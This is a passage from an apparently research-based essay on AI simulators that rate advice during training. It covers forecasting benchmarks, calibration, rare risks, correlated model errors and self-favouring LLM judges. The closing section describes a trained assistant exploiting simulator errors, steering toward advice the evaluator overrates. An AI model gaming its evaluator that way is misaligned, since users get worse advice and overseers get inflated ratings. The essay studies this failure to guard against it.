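A model with a search engine can also find later information during a test. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on 393 past forecasting questions, limiting Google to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major later information, and for 41% a page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. On 93 questions where an answer had leaked, a model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks.

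Sites often update old pages without changing the date. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023, and an article from 2016 had a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Some pages have the wrong date. An omission can also reveal the answer, for example when a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war.

Search rankings can also reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently. The choice of questions can leak information too. If a 2025 test uses only questions whose answers are already known, and it includes the question of whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

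*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a test designed to prevent such leaks. The test has 287 questions, posed as of 1 July 2026, after the training cutoffs of the eight main models tested. One asks whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first reported for the previous quarter. Models can search about 20 million news pages captured before that date, and the search results are ranked using only information from those pages. Models can also search the live web, but a language model that sees neither the question nor the answer first checks each page for information from after 1 July. It withheld 16% of the pages it checked.

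All eight models improved with search. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score fell from about 0.209 to 0.173. The news archive alone produced about four fifths of the average gain, so leaks are unlikely to explain most of it. On 54 questions with a matching prediction market, six models came close to or beat the market's forecast. However, on about a quarter of all questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search. In one case, every published forecast had overestimated a film's opening, and search only returned that consensus.

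The test has weaknesses. The researchers could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions, and the questions will stop being a valid test once developers train models on data from after July 2026. The test also covers only public events, and news archives don't contain private facts such as the savings of someone deciding whether to join a start-up.

### When the gap cannot be filled

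A simulator that cannot obtain a missing fact can simulate several possible users. Kempermann and colleagues recommend rating advice against profiles of people who differ in vulnerability, but acknowledge that covering many users and situations may be unworkable.

How a simulator fills in missing facts affects what an assistant learns. Suppose the assistant can say "join", "stay" or "join only if you have savings", and everyone follows the advice. If the simulator always simulates a user with savings, "join" and "join only if you have savings" both score 90%, so the assistant isn't rewarded for mentioning savings. If it simulates equal numbers of users with and without savings, "join" scores 70%, "stay" scores 80% and "join only if you have savings" scores 85%.

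During training, developers can write such facts into a simulated user's profile and withhold them from the assistant, as in the television shop. An assistant that asks about savings can then earn a higher reward than one that guesses. How much this helps depends on how well the simulated users match real ones. If nine in ten of them had savings, "join" would score 86%, only 3 points below the conditional advice.

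If nobody knows how common savings are, the simulator can report a range. "Join" leads to success in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on whether the user has savings, and "stay" in 80%, so neither is better for everyone. The conditional advice leads to success in 90% of cases for people with savings and 80% for people without, so it is at least as good as both alternatives for every user. If the other probabilities are right, the simulator can rank it first without estimating how many people have savings.

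When the only options are "join" and "stay", the simulator can decline to judge, and developers can leave that comparison out of training. *Knowing but Not Showing* similarly recommends that assistants ask or decline until they have more information. Wang and Suresh also accept an answer that states which country it applies to. But if developers discard every comparison that depends on a missing fact, the assistant gets the least training on questions that depend heavily on personal circumstances.

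## Overconfidence and rare severe outcomes

Even a simulator that has every relevant fact about a user can't predict with certainty whether a start-up will survive, so it has to give probabilities. The assistant learns to recommend gambles if the simulator assigns too much probability to the usual outcome, and to warn people off anything new if it assigns too much to disasters.

### Calibration and the Brier score

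A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Of 100 events that a model rates 70% likely, about 70 should happen, to use the example in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026). A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In the start-up example, joining works out for 90% of people with savings and 50% of people without, and half of the people asking have savings. Three simulators might forecast their success like this:

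| Forecast | Calibrated? | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for everyone | Yes | 0.21 |
| 90% with savings, 50% without | Yes | 0.17 |
| 90% for everyone | No, overconfident | 0.25 |

The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. For the 70% forecast it is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Li, Li and Cong, in their study of Polymarket questions, split the score into parts with a standard formula, the Murphy decomposition:

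Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on how mixed the outcomes are, so it is 0.21 for all three forecasts. Resolution measures how well a forecast separates people with different chances, and using the savings information improves the score by 0.04. Miscalibration worsens the overconfident forecast's score by (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04.

### How good AI forecasters are in 2026

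The best AI forecasters now roughly match the best human forecasters on standard questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction platforms. Several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', and one from Cassi AI ranked above them on the platform questions.

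The human forecasts date from July 2024, so the institute has to compare people and AI systems on different questions and adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also concedes that its extrapolation gets less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

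Another problem is that ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each platform question, which they can copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. 442 entries did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for multiple tests. The comparison is strict because the price in the prompts was ten days older. However, three quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard also scored no better than they would have by copying the older price. Half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so the market had already nearly settled them.

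Dominus also reports that the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without a market price in the prompt, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50. With the price in the prompt they scored 68.1, slightly below the 70.9 for copying the price. These models lack the tools of the leading systems, so the figures understate what AI can do. But a consequence simulator never has such a price, because nobody trades on whether a particular person will regret changing jobs.

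Metaculus, a forecasting platform, recruits professional forecasters for each of its competitions, so its human baseline is current. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the spring round, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots could not have copied them. Professionals still took the top four individual places in the summer.

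These results can fairly be called rough parity, but they come from specialized systems that search the news and often combine several forecasts. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems. A simulator that rates thousands of rollouts during training will probably be a single general model with little or no search.

### What these questions leave out

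One question in the spring round was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. The answer is a public number that comes out within months, and journalists write about it in advance. Someone who asks whether to leave their job wants to know if they will be better off in five years. News archives don't cover their life, and "better off" has no agreed definition. The answer also depends on what they do, so it requires conditional forecasts, where AI's record is less certain.

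ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved ones are mostly short-term. It also notes that the questions are already written for the models. In Good Judgment's own trials, models asked to write forecasting questions produced ambiguous ones and relied on data that didn't exist. A consequence simulator has to generate the possible outcomes itself, so it can't estimate the chance that someone will lose their house to a failed start-up unless it first generates that possibility.

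### A 2% chance of ruin

In the start-up example, 2% of the people who accept the advice lose 100. If a simulator produces 20 rollouts of someone who accepts, there is a 67% chance (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67) that none of them contains this loss. It takes 149 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once, and about 4,900 to estimate its frequency with a standard error of one tenth of the true value.

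Small batches therefore give erratic ratings. The true value of accepting is 3.6. If the other outcomes occur in their usual proportions, 20 rollouts without a severe loss give an estimate of about 5.7. There is a 27% chance of one severe loss, which lowers the estimate to 0.4, and a 6% chance of two or more, which makes accepting look harmful.

Suppose the simulator instead gives a probability, and puts the chance of ruin at 0%. Its expected Brier score is only 0.0004 worse than with the correct forecast of 2%, but the forecast omits a risk that lowers the value of accepting by 2 points. The logarithmic score is stricter. It is −log₂ of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so it becomes infinitely bad if an event forecast at 0% happens even once.

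| Predicted chance of ruin | Extra Brier score | Extra logarithmic score (bits) | Estimated value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0004 | infinite | 5.7 |
| 0.2% | 0.0003 | 0.04 | 5.5 |
| 2% (true) | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 0.0009 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.0064 | 0.07 | −4.9 |

Overestimating the chance of ruin does at least as much harm here as underestimating it. Once the predicted chance passes about 5.4%, accepting looks worse than staying, and the assistant learns to advise against a move that is good on average. Neither score depends on how bad the event is, so both columns of scores would be the same if ruin meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100.

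### How stated confidence compares with accuracy

Older models were often overconfident. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), Qwen-32B gave probabilities of almost 100% to events that happened half the time. GPT-4.1 was well calibrated for probabilities up to about 70% and overconfident above that.

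More recent results often show underconfidence instead. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models tended to avoid extreme probabilities, even when they were given prediction-market prices that implied near certainty. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading chatbots forecast all 104 matches. For each chatbot, the results it favored happened more often than it predicted. However, favorites did slightly better than usual in that tournament, which would make even a well-calibrated forecaster look underconfident.

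The form of the question also affects calibration. When the 2025 comparison with experts used a narrative prompt, two Claude Sonnet models gave a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Consequence simulators may have the same problem, since they usually present their predictions as stories. Stated confidence can also be coarse. On cases of rare disease, the models in *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) used only 5 to 14 distinct confidence values. A scale that coarse may not distinguish one chance in 50 from one in 500.

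### Exaggerated dangers

Rare events are hard to study because a forecaster may wait years for one. Lee and colleagues avoided the wait by using Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They paused 15 cities at two points each and ran each one forward 1,000 times, so they could count how often events such as disasters occurred. They then asked 24 models for forecasts.

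On 940 questions about events with a true chance of 5% or less, the true chance averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. No model did better than answering 5% every time. In the strategy game Freeciv, average forecasts for rare events ranged from 13% to 34%, when the true figure was 2%. A simulator that overestimated ruin this much would lead the assistant to advise against the start-up in nearly every case.

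Part of the gap arises because the researchers chose these questions for their low true probability. A forecaster who can't tell rare events from common ones will give middling probabilities to both, and so look alarmist on a set that contains only rare ones. This seems to have happened in Freeciv, where the models' forecasts barely followed the true probabilities and were too low on average for more likely events. The models also used little reasoning, and the size of the error depended on how the researchers asked. In Micropolis, more capable models exaggerated less.

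Questionnaires provide weaker evidence of exaggeration. According to *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, models' answers showed far more concern than people's about risks to health and morality, but often less concern when the questions were about taking risks.

### Neglected dangers

In other tests, models gave too little weight to unlikely outcomes. In a gambling task in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all five models chose as if unlikely events were less likely than they were, and did so more than people did.

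Lee and colleagues also asked models for ranges that should contain 90% of outcomes in Freeciv. The models' ranges contained between 22% and 77%, because they were too narrow, in the wrong place or both. At 150 turns ahead, the outcome was above the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, when it should have been 25%. Most quantities in the game kept growing faster than the models predicted.

Models can also miss the end of a boom. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models the start of a fast-growing series, such as an epidemic, hyperinflation or US house prices up to December 2005, and asked for a range of future values. More capable models gave worse forecasts at long horizons because they recognized the growth and extended it further. When the growth before a similar sudden drop was linear, more capable models did better, as usual. The fault disappears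 when researchers score only yes-or-no versions of the forecasts, as most forecasting benchmarks do.

The models usually had the relevant knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting prices in Brazil in the late 1980s, noted that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation. It then wrote "But following the trend..." and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high. Warning models that the trend might not continue made little difference to their forecasts for hyperinflation or COVID-19. Deciding whether to join a young company with fast-growing sales presents the same problem, because the person who joins depends on the growth lasting.

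These results are compatible with the exaggeration in Micropolis. A model may give a disaster too much weight when the question mentions it, but give a break in the trend too little weight when asked for a range or a story, because the request doesn't mention one. The same simulator could therefore overstate the risk of ruin when asked about it and almost never include ruin in a rollout.

### Samples that are too much alike

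Simulators that produce rollouts have to generate each outcome about as often as it really occurs, which takes more than stating a probability. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) tests this by asking models to generate samples from 40 known statistical distributions. The best model scored 32.64%. Some models had no useful representation of the distribution, and others had roughly the right shape but repeated a few values too often.

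Simulated people show the same lack of variety. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which "digital twins", simulated copies of real individuals, varied less than the real people on 154 of 164 measures. In one of the business experiments covered by *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the models' decisions varied much less than people's, and this explained more of the mismatch than any error in the average. In the medical study, nearly all the simulated patients made the same choice.

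More rollouts can't fully correct a simulator that underestimates a rare outcome. If a severe loss really occurs 2% of the time but the simulator produces it in only 0.2% of rollouts, a batch of 149 has only a 26% chance of containing one. A much larger batch would include the loss, but at a tenth of its real frequency.

### Getting rare outcomes into the estimate

The easiest remedy is to ask the simulator for the worst plausible outcomes before it estimates anything. The forecasting prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) takes a similar approach. It instructs the model to consider what would have to be true for the forecast to be wrong, and to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for what is truly impossible or certain. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* uses verbalized sampling, in which the model lists several possible answers with a probability for each, instead of giving one answer at a time.

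Asking the model to list possible disasters makes it less likely to omit them, but doesn't ensure that it gives them the right weight. Opus named the currency reform and then ignored it. Overestimating a danger is just as possible, since a detailed account of losing a house may make the loss seem likely. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) includes a prompt meant to prevent a similar mistake with news reports. It tells the model that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen, and that most such questions resolve "no". It therefore seems safer to have the simulator list the dangers first and estimate their probabilities in a separate step.

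That estimate can start from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Only nine of the 24 models predicted rare events in Freeciv better than the average rate from other games did, although 16 beat the equivalent figure in Micropolis. For personal advice, the rate has to come from comparable people. The outcomes of past joiners who had savings are a poor guide to the risks for someone without any.

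Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots on Metaculus average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. A minimum prevents forecasts of 0%, but it can badly inflate very small risks. If a simulator with a 1% minimum considers ten separate disasters that each have a 0.1% chance, it will estimate their combined risk at about 10% instead of about 1%.

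Importance sampling makes rare outcomes more common in the sample, then reweights the results to correct for this. Suppose developers make ruin occur in 20% of rollouts instead of 2%. They then multiply the weight of each rollout that ends in ruin by 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 and that of every other rollout by 0.98/0.80 = 1.225. The weighted average remains unbiased, and the chance that 20 rollouts contain no case of ruin falls from 67% to about 1%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method to measure how often a model produces harmful text. The researchers sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight the results to match the original.

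Importance sampling can fail for extremely rare events. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), it often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest events, while a different technique overestimated them. Even when importance sampling works, it recovers only the simulator's probability of an event. If the true probability of ruin is 2% but the simulator produces it 0.2% of the time, importance sampling will arrive at 0.2% with fewer rollouts, and the estimate will still be too low by a factor of ten.

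Developers can use logarithmic scoring to choose between simulators or train them. It heavily penalizes a forecast of 0%, but only if the event occurs in the test. If 100 people accept the start-up advice, there is a 13% chance that nobody is ruined, and a simulator that always predicts 0% would then get a perfect score under either rule.

Consistency checks can also catch some errors about rare outcomes. The chance of losing both savings and a house can't exceed the chance of losing savings, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%. If a simulator gives 10% to each of 12 mutually exclusive ways a job could end, the total is 120%, so some of the figures are too high. An omitted outcome is harder to catch, because the probabilities of the others can still add up to 100%.

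In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues trained a small model to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions, using the reasoning behind each forecast. This cut inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%. The accuracy gain therefore came mostly from reconsidering the evidence. The researchers did not report results for rare events separately.

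A simulator that includes the danger can reward advice that avoids it. Suppose the assistant adds "but don't put your house into the company", which reduces the loss from 100 to 5 but means missed opportunities worth 1. The warning reduces the expected loss by 95 times the chance of ruin, so it is worth giving if that chance is above about 1.05%. At the true chance of 2%, it raises the value of accepting by 0.9. A simulator that predicted 0.2% would penalize the warning, and one that predicted 10% would reward precautions that give up as much as nine times more in opportunities than this one does.

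In one case from Li, Yu and colleagues' Freeciv experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol put the chance of losing a city within 20 turns at 7% but still recommended higher taxes and more defenses. The player followed this advice and scored 8 points lower on average than with its original plan. No city fell in any run, with or without the precautions. The researchers picked this case afterwards as an example of failure, and four runs are too few to show that the precautions were a mistake. If the 7% was right, there was about a 75% chance that no city would fall in four runs without them.

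## Errors shared by the assistant and its simulator

A simulator's mistakes do more harm when the assistant makes the same ones. Suppose an assistant recommends a start-up because it predicts that the company's fast growth will continue. A simulator built from the same model will probably predict the same, so its rollouts show the growth continuing and the advice gets a high rating. RLHS allows developers to use the assistant's own model as the simulator. Models from different companies are not fully independent either, because they learn from much of the same text and get similar training on human preferences.

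Shared errors make a simulator's approval less informative. Say an assistant recommends 100 plans, of which 70 would work. A simulator that is right about 80% of plans, with errors unrelated to the assistant's, would approve 56 of the good plans and 6 of the bad ones, so 90% of the approved plans would work. Now suppose 20 of the 30 bad plans rest on a false assumption that the simulator also makes. It would approve all 20, plus 2 of the other 10, so only 72% of the approved plans would work, barely more than the 70% that would work without a simulator.

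Errors shared by the assistant and its simulator exist before any training against the simulator begins, and training then rewards the assistant for mistakes it was already making. Model exploitation is a different problem, in which training pushes the assistant toward whatever advice the simulator overrates.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Accurate models often agree because they are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed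 more in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging whether models share errors, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models can also appear to share an error when the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models had supposedly failed, and found that the models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed.

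Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. With ten options per question, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 81.1% of questions by chance. If they actually agreed on 90%, their similarity would be (0.90 − 0.811)/(1 − 0.811) = 0.47. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two nearly undecided models count as similar even if their top choices differ. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty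 explained little of the rise.

Similarity also affected how models graded each other. Without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

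Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched the reference labels 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

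It is still unclear why models share errors. Similar preference training is an obvious possible cause, and Goel and colleagues found that the rise in similarity was steeper among instruction-tuned models. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small open models on preferences, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from Metaculus. This figure exaggerates the similarity, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and an outcome that nobody could predict adds the same error to every forecast. The errors of two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points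 on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

### Do models favor their own answers?

A simulator might also favor advice because its own model wrote it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then each model ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average.

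A model can favor its own answers without recognizing them. If it considers a drug interaction important, it will mention the interaction in its answer and give credit for it as a judge. It may also fail to spot a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this second possibility by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. The judges often chose the replacement too. On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in four earlier experiments, although a smaller bias toward the judge's own answers remained. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports stronger self-preference when judges identified an answer as their own.

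The remedy for a consequence simulator's errors depends on their cause. Hiding who wrote the advice can reduce favoritism, but it doesn't help if the simulator lacks the knowledge to detect the advice's flaws, because it would then approve the same bad advice from anyone.

### Optimism about one's own plans

Programming provides a direct test, because the finished code either works or doesn't. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. They then asked a second copy of each model to review each solution and estimate the chance that it was correct.

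| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Models' favoritism toward their own solutions cannot explain these gaps. GPT was 23 points more confident in its own solutions than in those of other models, but Gemini was 19 points more confident in GPT's solutions than in its own. Every reviewer was overconfident about every author's solutions.

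Models also overestimate their chances of success before they start a task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models' predicted success rates on command-line tasks exceeded their actual rates by 13 to 41 percentage points. Barkan, Black and Sourbut found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) that every model they tested was overconfident, and that several leading models became more overconfident as a task went on.

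However, Bansal and colleagues found no such optimism when models predicted the results of machine learning ideas. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 were no more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08. This comparison could miss optimism that all the models share, but on average they predicted close to no change for ideas that made no difference. The setting may have discouraged optimism, since the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the results worse, and the models could see the code and the current score.

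*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) covers a task closer to advice than programming or machine learning, neither of which involves persuading a person to do something. Language models edited news to make it more acceptable to readers across party lines. The edits helped, but less than the models predicted. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users often rate an assistant more favorably than people do, which adds to the problem.

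In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) measured optimism without outcome data by asking models separately for the chance that something would succeed and the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, so a model that answers 70% and 40% leans 10 points toward success. Fourteen of the 16 models leaned toward success, including GPT-5.4 by 10.0 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward failure by 5.1 and 7.7 points. Like other consistency checks, this test cannot show which model's forecasts are more accurate.

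In the same study, instruction tuning reduced the bias toward predicting success in all five Qwen models tested and increased it in all four Llama models. A simulator from the assistant's own family may therefore share the assistant's bias. In other tasks, the optimism seems to come from training before instruction tuning. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to judge research proposals, and a Qwen model identified only 19% of the unsound ones both before and after instruction tuning.

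### Averaging several simulators

Developers could ask several simulators and average their predictions. If each simulator's error has variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the error of the average of k simulators has variance

s² × (r + (1 − r)/k).

This result comes from adding the k variances, each equal to s², to the k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to r × s², and dividing by k². With r = 0.6, the average of ten simulators has an error variance of 0.64 s², compared with 0.10 s² if their errors were independent. The ten are equivalent to about 1.6 independent simulators, and adding more cannot bring the variance below 0.60 s².

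| Correlation r | 3 simulators | 10 simulators | 100 simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 s² | 0.10 s² | 0.01 s² |
| 0.21 | 0.47 s² | 0.29 s² | 0.22 s² |
| 0.56 | 0.71 s² | 0.60 s² | 0.56 s² |
| 0.60 | 0.73 s² | 0.64 s² | 0.60 s² |

Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They measured a higher correlation, 0.56, among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes those three equivalent to only 1.4.

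The formula leaves out bias. If all ten simulators overstate the chance of success by 10 points, so does their average.

Majority votes have a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) treats each error as partly due to a factor that all the models share. If each model is right 80% of the time and the variables underlying their errors have a correlation of 0.6, a majority vote of even an unlimited number of models would be wrong about 14% of the time. A vote can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

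Agreement between models can make a bad prediction look well supported. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict success before any code existed, all three predictions matched on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Making the simulator more independent

Building the simulator from a model with a different developer and architecture would remove only part of the overlap in errors. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. There is also little evidence that agents score much higher when the simulated user comes from their own model family. In customer-service tests by Seshadri and colleagues, GPT-4o succeeded in 67.8% of tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, about the same as with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and well below its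 result with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A weaker model may add more to a panel of judges than another leading one. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Six leading judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. Adding five small judges raised that to 3.8, and majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own, because independence doesn't fully make up for weaker judgment.

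Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found a similar benefit in forecasting. Their best combination of five forecasts used two from a specially trained open model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok ranked third on its own, but removing it worsened the combined forecast the most because its forecasts differed from the others. The researchers chose the best combination on the same 113 questions they used to score it, so its advantage may be partly luck.

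Developers can also hide the assistant's reasoning from the simulator, which rarely needs it because the person receiving the advice usually doesn't see it either. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to its own earlier answer when it could see that answer, but not when the researchers attributed it to another model. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, reviewers that saw only the task were slightly better at telling successes from failures than reviewers that also saw the solution, though the differences could be due to chance. In one case, a reviewer that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk. Another copy of the model gave 82% after seeing a plausible solution, but the solution failed.

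Hiding authorship does not always reduce self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know who had made a selection, and that labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, self-preference was strong without names and slightly weaker with them. Hiding information also does not remove beliefs that the simulator shares with the assistant. A simulator that has never seen the assistant's reasoning can still make the same wrong assumption about the start-up's growth.

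Another approach is to have the simulator argue that the plan will fail before it gives a probability. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points. But GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on correct solutions and 12 on incorrect ones. A uniform drop like this brings the average closer to the truth but makes no difference to training that only compares answers. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for incorrect solutions, but the differences were not statistically significant with 100 tasks. In *SoundnessBench*, harsher instructions led models to approve fewer unsound proposals but also to reject more sound ones. A simulator of career advice would need to argue against staying in the job as hard as it argues against leaving, or the assistant would learn to recommend staying.

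Warning a model about its optimism helps less than stating in the question how often such attempts succeed. In Cho and Koshiyama's test, a warning lowered GPT-5.4's estimates by 3.6 points, about a third of its bias toward predicting success. When the question included the success rate, the bias disappeared in every model because the models repeated that rate. But the rate helps only if it comes from people similar to the person asking.

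Adding one independent forecast can reduce error more than adding many simulators. Suppose developers have ten simulators with r = 0.6 and add a human or statistical forecast whose errors are unrelated to theirs. If this forecast is as accurate as one simulator, the error variance of the best weighted average falls from 0.64 s² to 0.39 s². Even if the forecast has twice the error variance of a simulator, the average's error variance falls to 0.48 s², lower than any number of additional simulators could make it.

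Human forecasts may not be fully independent of the models' forecasts, because language models learn from what people write. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters overestimated and underestimated much the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87, but this is weak evidence because it covers only five topics. People also can't forecast thousands of rollouts during a training run. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to identify mistakes the judges share. For personal advice, those examples would have to include what actually happened to people.

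## How a trained assistant exploits simulator errors

An assistant can learn to rely on simulator errors that it did not share at the start. Advice gets a high predicted value either because it is good or because the simulator overrates it, and training on the predictions rewards both kinds of advice.

### What selection does on its own

The problem appears even without training, when developers pick the answer with the highest score. Suppose 16 candidate answers have true values drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the simulator scores each answer as its true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 standard normal values averages 1.77, so the best score averages 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5. True value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half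 of that score, and the chosen answer is worth only about 1.25, even though the simulator's errors average zero over all 16 answers.

If the simulator's errors have standard deviation s, the share of the winning score that reflects the answer's real value is 1/(1 + s²). With s = 2, the winning score averages 3.9, but the answer's real value averages 0.8.

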